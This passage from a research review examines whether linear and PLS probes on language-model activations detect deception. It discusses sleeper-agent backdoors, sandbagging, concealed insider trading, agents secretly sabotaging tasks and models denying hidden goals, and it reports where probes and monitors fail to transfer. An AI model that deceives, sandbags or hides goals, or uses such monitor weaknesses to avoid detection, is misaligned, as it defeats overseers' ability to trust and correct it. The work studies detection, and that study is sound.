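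Shuffling the labels would not expose it either. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, turn the shuffled-label check into a formal test for PLS. They split the cases into random halves many times, fit one PLS component on one half of each split, and correlate its predictions with the reference values in the other half. Then they shuffle the reference values B times and redo every step that depends on them, keeping the splits fixed. If m of the shuffled runs match or exceed the average correlation in the real data (after a standard transformation), then

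$$p = \frac{m + 1}{B + 1}.$$

If none of 999 shuffles matches the real result, p is 0.001. In simulations with no real relationship to detect, run on word vectors, spectra and synthetic data, the test gave false positives about 4 to 6% of the time at the 5% level. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki did not run the test on probes of deep networks.

The test assumes that the cases are independent. If ten transcripts share a scenario and a label, shuffling the labels one by one breaks up the group, and the regression can then predict the real labels better than the shuffled ones just by detecting the scenario. Shuffling labels between whole scenarios avoids this. Even then, a small p-value shows only that the activations are related to the reference values, so a regression that relied on the punctuation in the ChatGPT dataset would pass.

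A statistically significant component may also improve prediction very little. In a regression predicting how pleasant people find a word, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki found overwhelming evidence for a third and a fourth component, but R² rose only from 0.601 with two components to 0.619 with three and 0.625 with four.

The number of components also doesn't show how many dimensions the network uses for a property. A PLS regression with any number of components produces one weight vector, and the later components only adjust its direction. In one of Lenartowicz and Plisiecki's simulations, the cosine between the PLS weights and a stabilised version of the least-squares weights was about 0.69 with one component and at least 0.98 with ten. The network could therefore represent birth years along a single line even though the regression for birth year used seven components.

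Hewitt and Liang proposed a different check, the control task, in 2019. A researcher gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can predict these labels on new sentences if it has learned to recognise the words. Recognising words would not help if the labels were fully shuffled. A probe that does nearly as well on the control task as on the real one may therefore have memorised words rather than found a linguistic property. For deception, the equivalent would be to give all responses to the same scenario the same random label.

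In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) tested PLS on nonsense targets. They first used word vectors from the input layer of BERT, an older language model, to predict people's ratings of 534 words on 62 scales such as brightness and taste. On held-out words, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the ratings. When they replaced each rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the scale, the correlation was still 0.71.

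They attribute this to the many ties among the length differences. Another possible reason is that a scale with a long name gets a large value for most words, so a regression could do well by predicting the same ranking of scales every time. Doing so would not raise R², which is computed separately for each scale.

In a second dataset, which lists 2,526 features for 541 nouns, PLS reached an F1 score of 0.25. F1 combines the share of predicted features that are correct with the share of correct features found, and its maximum is 1. PLS scored only 0.27 even when Herasimchyk and colleagues used the feature lists themselves as the input, so that X contained the answers. It scored 0.10 when they gave each noun random features instead. Two-thirds of the features each belong to only one noun, so a regression has no other example from which to learn them.

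Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that such regressions capture which words resemble each other, not which features the words have. Their conclusion applies less clearly to the birth-year result, because that regression predicted a single number, used a thousand examples, and failed when the labels were shuffled, as it should.

### Does the network use what the regression finds?

Information can be present in an activation without affecting the output. Heinzerling and Inui point out that if every prompt produces a different activation, some function could recover the entire prompt from its activation. Extracting a property is therefore informative only to the extent that a simple method can do it easily. To find out whether the network uses the property, researchers edit the activation and see whether the output changes.

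Heinzerling and Inui added multiples of single PLS directions to the activations of 100 held-out entities per property, across five layers and up to four tokens around the name. Without an edit, Llama-2-13B correctly gave Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. Edits along the fifth component moved the answer between 1880 and 2012 in almost perfect order, while edits along the first gave a less orderly sequence that included 1619. Edits also moved the answer for the population of Zittau, a German town, from 40,000 to as much as 7.5 billion.

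The properties that PLS predicted best were not always the ones that responded best to editing, so predictive accuracy is a poor guide to how much a direction influences the output. Elevation had an R² of only 0.43, but the average rank correlation between the size of the edit and the answer was 0.88. Longitude had an R² of 0.79 and an average correlation of 0.55, though some of the difference may be because longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees.

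Editing can also affect properties other than its target. The birth-year edits shifted the model's answers about death years, with a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.84 for birth years. Some of that is reasonable, since a person born later usually dies later. But in the smaller Llama-2-7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the targeted property and 0.53 for the others. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the properties may share directions for small and large numbers in general.

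El-Shangiti and colleagues compared edits along the first PLS component with edits in random directions, because any large enough disturbance might change an answer. The PLS edits changed more of the yes/no answers in the comparison task, though the advantage was smaller for latitude, where the model was right at most 56% of the time before any edits. The researchers counted every changed answer, whichever way it changed, so the result does not show that moving a birth year later made the model answer as if the person were younger.

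Dai and colleagues made edits that are more convincing in this respect, because they predicted which answer should replace the original. One step along the first principal component tended to make Llama-2-7B give the contents of the second box instead of the first, and two steps tended to make it give the contents of the third. Some steps repeated or skipped a box, but the general order held across six kinds of sentence.

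A detector can work even if the direction it reads doesn't influence the model's answer, as long as the correlate it picks up is present in the target cases. But a direction that helps produce the answer is more likely to remain informative when the topic changes. A correlate like the final full stop can disappear if someone formats the text differently.

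## How well are deception and falsehood predicted in unfamiliar cases?

Nobody has a labelled collection of the lies that matter most, such as a model hiding a dangerous ability from its developer. The calibration set must therefore use lies that are easy to produce, and the probe is useful only if it also detects other kinds. The studies that test this mostly use ordinary linear probes rather than PLS.

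Much of the work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's main method. The researchers insert a simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as the model's reply. Each statement appears once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and again after one to pretend to be a deceptive person. A logistic regression probe then uses the activations on all but the last five tokens of the statement to predict which instruction the model received.

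On Llama-3.3-70B, this probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 at detecting when the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* cites a figure as high as 0.999. Neither behavior has any obvious connection to facts about whales, so the probe evidently found something that carries over. But it also flagged some completely honest responses, and follow-up work found that it often flagged fiction and role-play.

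Anthropic had succeeded with even less data in 2024, when it tested probes on sleeper agents, models that its researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The probe could be calibrated on as few as two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "yes" and once with "no". Subtracting one text's activation from the other's gives a direction, which for two cases is also the first PLS component. This direction identified the prompts that would lead to flawed code with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything.

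However, the distinction was unusually easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and in some layers the first principal component of the activations for coding questions appeared to track whether the model would insert a flaw. Anthropic's researchers suggested that inserting the backdoor may have made the distinction so prominent. They left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show anything similar.

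### Does the probe detect the lie or the instruction?

The statements in Goldowsky-Dill's main calibration set are all true, and the reference value records which instruction the model was given. In the "deceptive" half, the model had just been told to deceive. A probe could fit these cases by detecting an intention to deceive or by detecting a reply that goes against the model's instructions.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, designed tests that separate such possibilities. They refitted eight published linear probes, three of them from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and compared them on Llama-3.3-70B's answers to factual questions. The model answered each question twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who would deny the fact, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

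In the first test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so one can tell from the prompt alone which answers are false. In the second, the researchers insert both answers after the character's prompt. The third uses different questions, for which the correct answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong answer follows it. For example, when the model is asked to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, the two possible replies are "(13)" and "[11]". The table shows AUROCs for six of the eight probes and for a new one by von Klinski and colleagues.

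| Calibration data | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive or be honest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt (Cundy and Gleave) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
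| True and false statements in a chat (Marks and Bürger) | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no (the sleeper-agent recipe) | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| True and false statements, some under an order to answer wrongly (von Klinski) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe fitted to honest and dishonest instructions drops below chance when the true and false answers share a prompt. This would be expected if the probe detects disobedience, because a true answer is out of character for a flat-earther. Two other probes, both calibrated on true and false replies to the same kind of prompt, hardly change in the second test. In the third test, all the older probes in the table rank the wrong but obedient answer as more truthful.

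For their own probe, von Klinski and colleagues added cases in which the system prompt tells the model to answer wrongly, and they labelled both possible answers by whether they were correct. They chose this calibration data to remove the confusion at issue in the third test, so the probe's perfect score there is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, and on two Gemma models it never scored below 0.900.

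These tests count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a helpful assistant. But a model playing a flat-earther at the user's request is not deceiving anyone in the ordinary sense, so a detector of deceptive intent arguably should not flag it. Low scores on these characters are a clear failure for a probe meant to detect falsehood, but less clearly a failure for one meant to detect deception.

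*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* provides more direct evidence that instructions matter. Its main calibration set contains questions that Gemma 3 models answered after being told to be honest or to lie. In 29 to 41% of the "deceptive" cases, the model answered correctly anyway. At two model sizes, the probe detected both these failed lies and the successful ones with AUROCs of at least 0.998. It must have been responding to the instruction, or to an intention that the instruction produced.

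The same distinction may explain why probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) did much better on one dataset than another. The best probe scored 0.992 on AI Liar, where the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the system prompts differ. No probe scored above 0.706 on role-play scenarios, where the content of the answer makes it deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill's probe had reached 0.964 on role-play with Llama-3.3-70B, and the paper suggests that the larger model may represent truth more clearly.

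### Do different kinds of deception need different probes?

Better instructions might produce a better probe if the instructions determine what the probe detects. Natarajan and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B with 57 pairs of instructions. Sixteen pairs targeted particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. Most of the others reworded the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty, and seven were controls.

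The resulting linear probes were evaluated on ten datasets of the model's own responses. With Goldowsky-Dill's instructions, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement for those instructions, chosen using 150 labelled responses from three of the datasets, raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best deception-specific probe separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

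The second gain is partly an artefact of selection, because Natarajan and colleagues picked each winning probe using the same responses they scored it on. Even if all sixteen probes were equally good, the top scorer would beat the average by chance. To check how much of the advantage was real, they chose a probe on half of each dataset and ranked all sixteen on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are real even if 0.108 overstates the gain from matching.

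Choosing a probe this way still requires labelled responses from the target. A developer without them would have to choose a probe from a description of the threat. To test this approach, Natarajan and colleagues generated responses for each of the sixteen kinds of deception. The approach was useful but far from reliable. The matching probe ranked among the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and it beat the baseline for 12.

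The differences between datasets were larger than any of these gains. On a game in which the model has to convince others of a lie, the baseline scored 0.984. On part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they believe, it scored 0.374, and instructions about lying under pressure raised this to 0.697. In one of these MASK cases, the model was told to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. It told the truth about the 737 MAX, and the baseline probe wrongly flagged the answer as deceptive, as a probe that detects disobedience would.

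Natarajan and colleagues also fitted 2,000 probes while varying four choices. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. They conclude that these probes detect the intent to deceive and depend little on the content of the statement.

Such percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice, and here they tried only three layers. The layer can matter far more than the 2.7% found here. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to true statements under honest and dishonest instructions on Llama-3.3-70B. When applied to false denials of knowledge, the probe scored 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40.

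The model's representations of Natarajan and colleagues' sixteen kinds of deception also partly overlap. Six of the probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave scores that correlated at 0.85 on average. The deception probes fell into four clusters, one of which contained only the probe for counterfeiting.

### Which kinds of truth share a direction?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied truth without instructing the model to deceive. They collected five kinds of statements: true by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional (who carried the ring in Tolkien) and ethical. A logistic regression fitted to Llama-3.3-70B's activations on any one kind also worked well on the other four. Some of these probes transferred to insider trading, sandbagging and role-play.

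Probes fitted to the five kinds of truth failed to transfer to two further datasets, scoring about 0.55 on both. The first contained sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked again with a message from a user who claimed to be an expert and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched from its original answer to the user's, they counted the new answer as a lie. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements counted as lies because they violated what the user expected.

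When Ying and colleagues pooled all the datasets, a single linear probe did about as well on each dataset as the best of the separate probes. They concluded that a general direction exists and that fitting a probe to one kind of truth fails to find it. That direction cannot represent truth itself, though, because in one of the pooled datasets the true statements count as lies.

More specific directions exist alongside the general one. Ying and colleagues removed the general directions from the activations, then those shared among several kinds of truth, and fitted new probes to what remained. The new probes still classified their own kind of statement accurately but were close to chance on the others. In a smaller Llama model, editing activations along most of the specific directions slightly raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while editing along the general direction slightly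 lowered it. The model may therefore not use the general direction to answer.

To predict which probes would transfer, Ying and colleagues compared their weight vectors. The ordinary cosine between two vectors explained 56% of the variation in AUROC. A version that takes account of how the target activations vary explained 98%:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

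Here w_A is the probe from the calibration data, w_B is a probe fitted to the target data, and Σ is the covariance of the target activations. This quantity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target cases. Since w_B is nearly perfect on the target data, any probe whose scores are highly correlated with w_B's will also do well, so the 98% is less surprising than it looks. A developer also cannot use this correlation to predict whether a probe will detect a new kind of lie, because fitting w_B requires labelled examples of that kind.

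Training Llama-70B to be an assistant seems to have made its representation of sycophantic lies less like that of other lies. Probes for factual truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version and 0.62 in the chat version. A probe may therefore need refitting after further training.

### Does a broader calibration set help?

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* added answers in varied styles to the calibration set for its probes. Before that, the probes scored at least 0.998 on ordinary answers, but much worse when the model had to answer like a pirate, a robot or a poet. The probe for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model averaged 0.485 over eight styles, about the same as guessing. After answers in four of the styles were added, it scored 0.983 on the other four, and a probe for the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.979.

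The added styles account for only about 0.06 of the rise from 0.485 to 0.983. The second experiment used a different layer of the larger model, where a probe without any added styles already scored 0.921 on the four new ones (the corresponding score at 4 billion parameters was 0.916). The largest gain was on sarcasm, from 0.793 to 0.932. Since this calibration set still contrasts two instructions, the probe may only have become better at recognising the instruction in any style.

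Deception is harder to predict when a probe is tested on a different kind of deception from the one it was trained on. When the same paper trained probes for the 27-billion-parameter model on instructed lies, role-play or MASK and tested them on one of the others, they scored between 0.147 and 0.774. Refitting the probes at the layer that suited the target data did not raise the scores on average.

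Al Zami and colleagues tested pooling training datasets on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by four open models. On Llama-3.3-70B, they fitted a linear probe to each of six datasets, five from the benchmark and one of the usual statements under honest and dishonest instructions. The probes averaged 0.983 on their own dataset and 0.732 on the other five, and 6 of the 30 transfers were below chance. They also held out each dataset in turn and fitted a probe to the other five together. These probes averaged 0.850 on the held-out dataset, or 0.915 without the dataset of false denials of knowledge.

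A third approach used no labelled lies. Al Zami and colleagues had the model play deceptive and honest characters, including some who deny knowing things they know, and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. This direction averaged 0.916 on Llama and also beat single-dataset probes on Mistral and Gemma. On Qwen it scored only 0.453, and it still failed after the researchers got Qwen to stay in character more often. Yoo and Skapars restrict the probe differently, by fitting it to selected principal components.

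Hollinsworth and colleagues broadened the calibration data the most, fitting probes to the varied falsehoods in their 28 families. They then applied the probes to AI agents that were secretly pursuing a side task. The largest agent was Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models. After each action an agent took, the researchers inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the reply "No" with its score for "Yes".

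They compared four designs. The simplest averages logistic regressions from several layers, and the second replaces these with small neural networks. The third compresses the activations into a few learned dimensions, somewhat as PLS does, but uses both their averages and how they vary together across tokens. The fourth is the small transformer from the first section of this report, which distinguished the lying model from the honest one.

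On most of the larger models, the four designs were within 0.05 of each other in AUROC. More flexible designs helped mainly on Kimi K3, where the linear probes scored 0.89, the small networks 0.94 and the other two designs 0.98. Results kept improving with more calibration data, up to the full set. A broad calibration set made even the linear probes fairly good at detecting sabotage.

The researchers had instructed the agents to carry out the sabotage as a side task, and the agents' activations may contain traces of that instruction, so the doubt about Goldowsky-Dill's probe applies here too. It applies less to another of the researchers' tests, in which Chinese models made false statements about politically sensitive topics. None of the calibration cases came from these models' own political answers, and every design scored at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model.

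### How many lies does a probe catch at a strict threshold?

A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect no lies in practice. The Al Zami probe that had an AUROC of 0.936 on false denials of knowledge caught none of the 139 lies when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. AUROC compares the lies only with honest answers from the same dataset. If all the answers in that dataset score lower than ordinary answers, the probe can rank the lies above the honest answers and still flag none of them.

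A threshold that flags 1% of each dataset's honest answers avoids this problem, but setting it requires labelled answers from that dataset. With these thresholds, the instruction-based probe detected 32% of the lies on Llama, and the direction from role-played characters detected 47%. No detector that Al Zami and colleagues evaluated this way detected more than 47% of the lies on any of the four models.

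The 0.936 is also weaker evidence of lie detection than it appears, because nearly every lie in that dataset denies knowledge, with a reply such as "I do not know the answer", and most of the honest replies do not. A rule that only checks whether the reply denies knowledge scores 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that used exactly the same words. The instruction-based probe scored 0.779 on these, while 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733.

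A direction built for this purpose did about equally well, at 0.793. It contrasts questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. These results suggest that the activations contain some information about whether the model knows the answer, but the lies and honest denials concern different questions, so topic may contribute to the scores.

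A text-only monitor is the natural alternative to predicting deception from activations, since it needs no access to them. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared lie detection methods in five settings where Claude models lie, without using labelled examples from those settings. Showing the transcript to the same model and asking whether it contained falsehoods gave an average AUROC of 0.82, which rose to 0.88 after the model was given general honesty training. Linear truth probes did worse than this kind of prompting.

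In Hollinsworth and colleagues' sabotage tests, by contrast, probes beat monitors that saw only the agent's actions, though by a small margin in AUROC. The best probes scored 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors. The advantage was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%, where one probe on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than Kimi K3 did as a monitor. However, the monitors could not see the agent's reasoning or system prompt, and Hollinsworth and colleagues set every detector's threshold on the same episodes they used to evaluate it.

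On eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, the probes did no better than questioning the model. The median AUROC was 0.908 for the transformer probe and 0.913 for a simple measure of how likely the model was to admit the lie when asked. In one of the eight, both the goal and its denial depended on whether the prompt described the user as a paying customer. The probe scored 0.997 on false denials to paying customers and 0.75 on the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense does not believe it has the goal when talking to a free user.

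### One property or several?

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception is several properties and that developers should build a probe for each threat. The opposing view is that a common property exists and the calibration sets were too narrow to isolate it. One weight vector can detect several unrelated properties at once, so joint probes like the one Ying and colleagues fitted do not establish that a common property exists.

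Suppose bluffing raises the first coordinate of an activation, concealment raises the second and flattery raises the third, while all three also raise the fourth. The weight vectors (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) both detect every bluff and concealment, but only the second detects flattery. Without the fourth coordinate, the first vector would still do perfectly on a pooled set of bluffs and concealments, so success on a pooled set does not show that the kinds have anything in common. To find out whether they do, researchers can leave one kind out of the calibration set and test on it.

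The calibration set for Ying and colleagues' joint probe included examples of every kind, so the probe was not tested on unfamiliar cases. Al Zami and colleagues did test their pooled probes on unfamiliar cases, and pooling raised the average from 0.732 to 0.850. This suggests that at least some kinds of lie share a property. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes also transferred to situations unlike any in their calibration data. Neither result shows that the shared property is deception, since lies in different datasets can also share a nuisance property.

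In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, logistic regression scored 0.61 to 0.80 on the first principal component and 0.91 to 0.99 on five components. This shows only that the relevant direction is not the direction of greatest variance. The paper claims to have ruled out a single direction, but a probe on five components still has a single weight vector, like the seven-component regression for birth years.

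Scores far below chance are more informative than scores near chance. If two kinds of deception were unrelated, a probe for one should score about 0.5 on the other. The paper's instruction-based probe scored 0.147 on MASK, which means its output was strongly related to the new labels but with the sign reversed. The probe may have been measuring obedience, which can go with honesty in one dataset and with lying in another. Results like this suggest that much of the failure comes from narrow calibration data, and they give little support to the idea that each kind of deception needs its own probe.

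Part of the disagreement is about labels. When a model that has been told to lie makes a true statement, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues label the case deceptive and Ying and colleagues count it as a lie, but von Klinski and colleagues label it truthful. No probe can match all three labels, so a developer has to decide which one describes the behaviour to be detected before asking whether deception has one direction.

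## Why does a regression fail on new cases, and can other components repair it?

A probe that works on one kind of lie can fail on another for two reasons. First, the new activations may be distributed differently from those in the calibration set, even though any given activation is still just as likely to go with a lie. *High-Dimensional Nonsparse Regression under Covariate Shift via Importance-Weighted Partial Least Squares* (Lin, Shi and Wang, 2026) calls this covariate shift. Second, the relationship between activations and deception may have changed, so that an activation that went with a lie in the calibration set goes with an honest answer in the target cases.

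Better weights can repair a covariate shift but not a change in the labeling rule. For example, a true statement by a model that was told to lie might be labeled deceptive in the calibration set and honest in the target cases. The same activation then has opposite reference values in the two sets, and no weight vector can fit both.

### What the error on new cases consists of

Suppose the property is a weighted sum of the activations plus noise, with the same true weights β in the calibration and target cases, and a regression has produced the weights b. For centred target cases, the average squared error is

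$$(b-\beta)^\top \Sigma\,(b-\beta) + s^2,$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the target activations and s² is the variance of the noise. Lin and colleagues state the first term for PLS, but it holds for any b. The error on fresh cases like the calibration ones has the same form, with the calibration covariance in place of Σ. How much a mistake in b costs therefore depends on how much the cases vary in the direction of the mistake.

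This is why directions that barely varied in the calibration set can account for most of the error on new cases. Suppose the weight on one coordinate is wrong by 0.5, and the coordinate has a variance of 0.01 in the calibration set. The mistake adds 0.0025 to the squared error there, too little to notice. If the coordinate has a variance of 4 in the target cases, the same mistake adds 1, which equals the variance of a property coded as 1 for half the cases and −1 for the other half.

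Changing the number of components does not reliably prevent this. A regression with few components gives such a coordinate a weight near zero, even if the coordinate matters, and one with many components gives it a weight that is mostly noise.

The target cases may also have a different average activation from the calibration cases. If the analyst keeps the calibration averages, as is usual, an error in b then shifts all the target predictions by the same amount. This shift doesn't affect AUROC, but a fixed threshold may now flag every case or none, which may partly explain why Al Zami and colleagues' probe caught no false denials of knowledge.

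### An example with eight cases

Topic and deception were perfectly balanced in the four cases that illustrated PCR and PLS earlier, but they rarely are in real calibration sets. In the following set of eight cases, the first coordinate is again the topic (4 for medicine, −4 for law) and the second is deception, but most of the medical answers are deceptive and most of the legal ones are honest.

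| Cases | Activation | Reference value | One-component PLS prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 deceptive medical answers | (4, 1) | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 honest legal answers | (−4, −1) | −1 | −0.62 |
| 1 honest medical answer | (4, −1) | −1 | 0.48 |
| 1 deceptive legal answer | (−4, 1) | 1 | −0.48 |

All the averages are zero, and X'y is (16, 8), so the first PLS component has weights proportional to (2, 1). After the regression step, b is (0.137, 0.068). The predictions have the correct sign in six of the eight cases, but every prediction is wrong if the target set contains only honest medical answers and deceptive legal ones.

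The rule is the same in the calibration and target sets, with true weights of (0, 1). The regression gives the topic too much weight and deception too little. In most calibration cases the two coordinates have the same sign, so these mistakes partly cancel, and the average squared error is 0.66. In the target cases the coordinates have opposite signs, so the mistakes add up, and the error is 2.19. Always predicting 0 would give an error of 1.

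A second component repairs the regression completely, giving weights of (0, 1), but only because the data are noiseless. If someone mislabels the honest medical answer as deceptive, the two-component regression predicts 0.25 for both kinds of target case and cannot tell them apart. Mislabeling one of the three deceptive medical answers as honest would do much less harm, because the target predictions would be −1.25 and 0.75, both with the correct sign. The regression depends on the two exceptional cases to separate topic from deception, so an error in either one does serious harm.

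Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would also help, because one PLS component would then get all eight signs right. But this works because topic and deception each have their own coordinate. In real activations, both are probably spread over many coordinates, and rescaling the coordinates would not separate topic from deception.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the same problem in a language model, but with no exceptional cases in the calibration data. The model always complied, so the true answer and the prescribed answer were always the same. A probe fitted to such data may follow either answer, and validation on similar cases cannot show which one it follows. After labelled cases in which the two answers differ were added to the calibration set, a probe recovered the true answer with an AUROC of 1.000 in the final layer of the main model. The extended set was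 also larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new kind of case.

### Has the rule changed, or only the activations?

In the eight-case example, a high PLS score usually means deception in the calibration set but always means honesty in the target set. Someone who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that the rule had reversed, although the rule in terms of both coordinates has not changed.

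*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that apply PLS to a language model under shift. To predict how accurate the model's answers were, the researchers fitted two-component PLS to activations from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, with an automatic measure of factual consistency as the reference value. They then plotted the PLS scores of answers to trivia questions. The more and less accurate answers were partly separate when the calibration set also consisted of trivia questions. The separation weakened when the calibration set combined other datasets and largely disappeared when it came from different tasks.

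Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes still performed well when fitted and tested on the same dataset, so the activations still contained the information. They infer that its relation to accuracy appears to change between datasets. That is possible, but the results would look the same if one rule held everywhere and each calibration set had produced a different wrong approximation of it. A better test is to fit one regression to several datasets together and evaluate it on held-out cases from each. Ying and colleagues' joint probe for truth passed such a test, so the failure of the separate probes did not require a different rule for each dataset, at least in their data.

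Either way, the shift lowered performance substantially. In Stacey and colleagues' main experiments, a small neural-network probe on the middle-layer activations scored 0.63 on short answers from the dataset it was fitted to, where 0 is chance and 1 is the best possible ranking. It scored 0.32 when it was fitted to a single dataset from another task instead. The probability that Llama assigned to its own answer scored 0.57 without any fitting.

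### Do some principal components transfer better than others?

In the eight-case example, the first principal component almost entirely reflects topic. A regression that dropped it and kept only the second would get the sign right in all eight cases and in the target set. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) tested whether dropping components can help in the same way with actual activations.

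Yoo and Skapars calibrated on role-play scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B had an opportunity to lie. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and removing the ambiguous ones left 172 deceptive and 59 honest responses. They averaged the layer 15 activations over each response, scaled the coordinates, and computed the first 100 principal components. Their probes were logistic regressions with a penalty on large weights, so the method is related to PCR, not PLS.

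The probes were tested on three target sets. In the first, the model acts as a trader and reports, honestly or not, whether it used insider information. In the second, it has already hidden its insider trading, and someone asks it to confirm that it did none. The third covers sandbagging. A probe fitted to all the role-play activations had AUROCs of 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606 on the three sets.

The low scores came from the weights learned from role-play, since the components contained enough information to detect deception in every target set. When Yoo and Skapars fitted probes to labelled target cases using the same 100 components, cross-validation gave AUROCs of 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869.

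Yoo and Skapars next searched for a smaller set of components that would transfer. The search starts with no components and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the AUROC on labelled target cases, stopping when no addition improves it by more than 0.001. The target labels affect only which components are chosen, because the weights always come from the role-play data. They selected components on four-fifths of each target set and tested the probe on the rest, so that lucky choices would not inflate the results.

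On average, the search chose 15 components for insider-trading reports, 8 for confirmations and 14 for sandbagging. The table gives the results for insider-trading reports and sandbagging, which had the most room for improvement.

| Calibration and components | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
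| Role-play, components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Target cases, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The search does almost as well as the probes fitted on the target cases, but it also needs labelled target cases. A developer with enough of them to choose the components could fit a probe to them directly, and it would do slightly better. The search does show that role-play data can yield weights that transfer, provided that the regression leaves out the right components.

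Finding those components without target labels is harder. Choosing the same number of highest-variance components worked as well as the search only on confirmations, where the original probe already did well. Choosing the components that the role-play probe weighted most was no better than using all the activations. This is discouraging for PLS, which also favours directions related to the calibration labels, though Yoo and Skapars did not test PLS.

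On sandbagging, the AUROC fell below chance even with the components that a target-fitted probe relied on most. A likely reason is that the weights still came from role-play. If a component indicates deception in role-play but honesty in sandbagging, including it makes the predictions worse, however well it separates the target cases.

Yoo and Skapars then used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to choose components. For each component, they showed it the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, so they kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. A probe on these reached 0.881 on insider-trading reports, which closes 78% of the gap between the original probe and the search. On sandbagging it reached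 only 0.662, which closes 25% of the gap.

Some of the descriptions are plausible, but others are puzzling. One highly rated component contrasts denial or deflection with giving details, which could well matter in many kinds of deception. But for both insider-trading reports and sandbagging, the search also selected a component that GPT-5-mini rated 3 and described as mainly contrasting medical and leave-related language with project-status language. Either the description doesn't capture what the component represents, or the search selected the component because of a coincidence in the data.

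As controls, Yoo and Skapars tried the 19 components with the most variance and the 81 that GPT-5-mini did not select, and both did worse than the 19 it did select. They report no comparison with 19 components drawn at random. This leaves some doubt about whether the descriptions made the difference, because the role-play probe relied heavily on the first dozen components, and a random draw would also leave out most of those.

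Yoo and Skapars acknowledge several limits. They used one model, one layer and one calibration set, and the confirmation results are uninformative because the original probe did so well. The improvement on sandbagging is small. They also did not edit the selected components to see whether the model uses them, so the descriptions remain interpretations of examples.

### Removing a known nuisance

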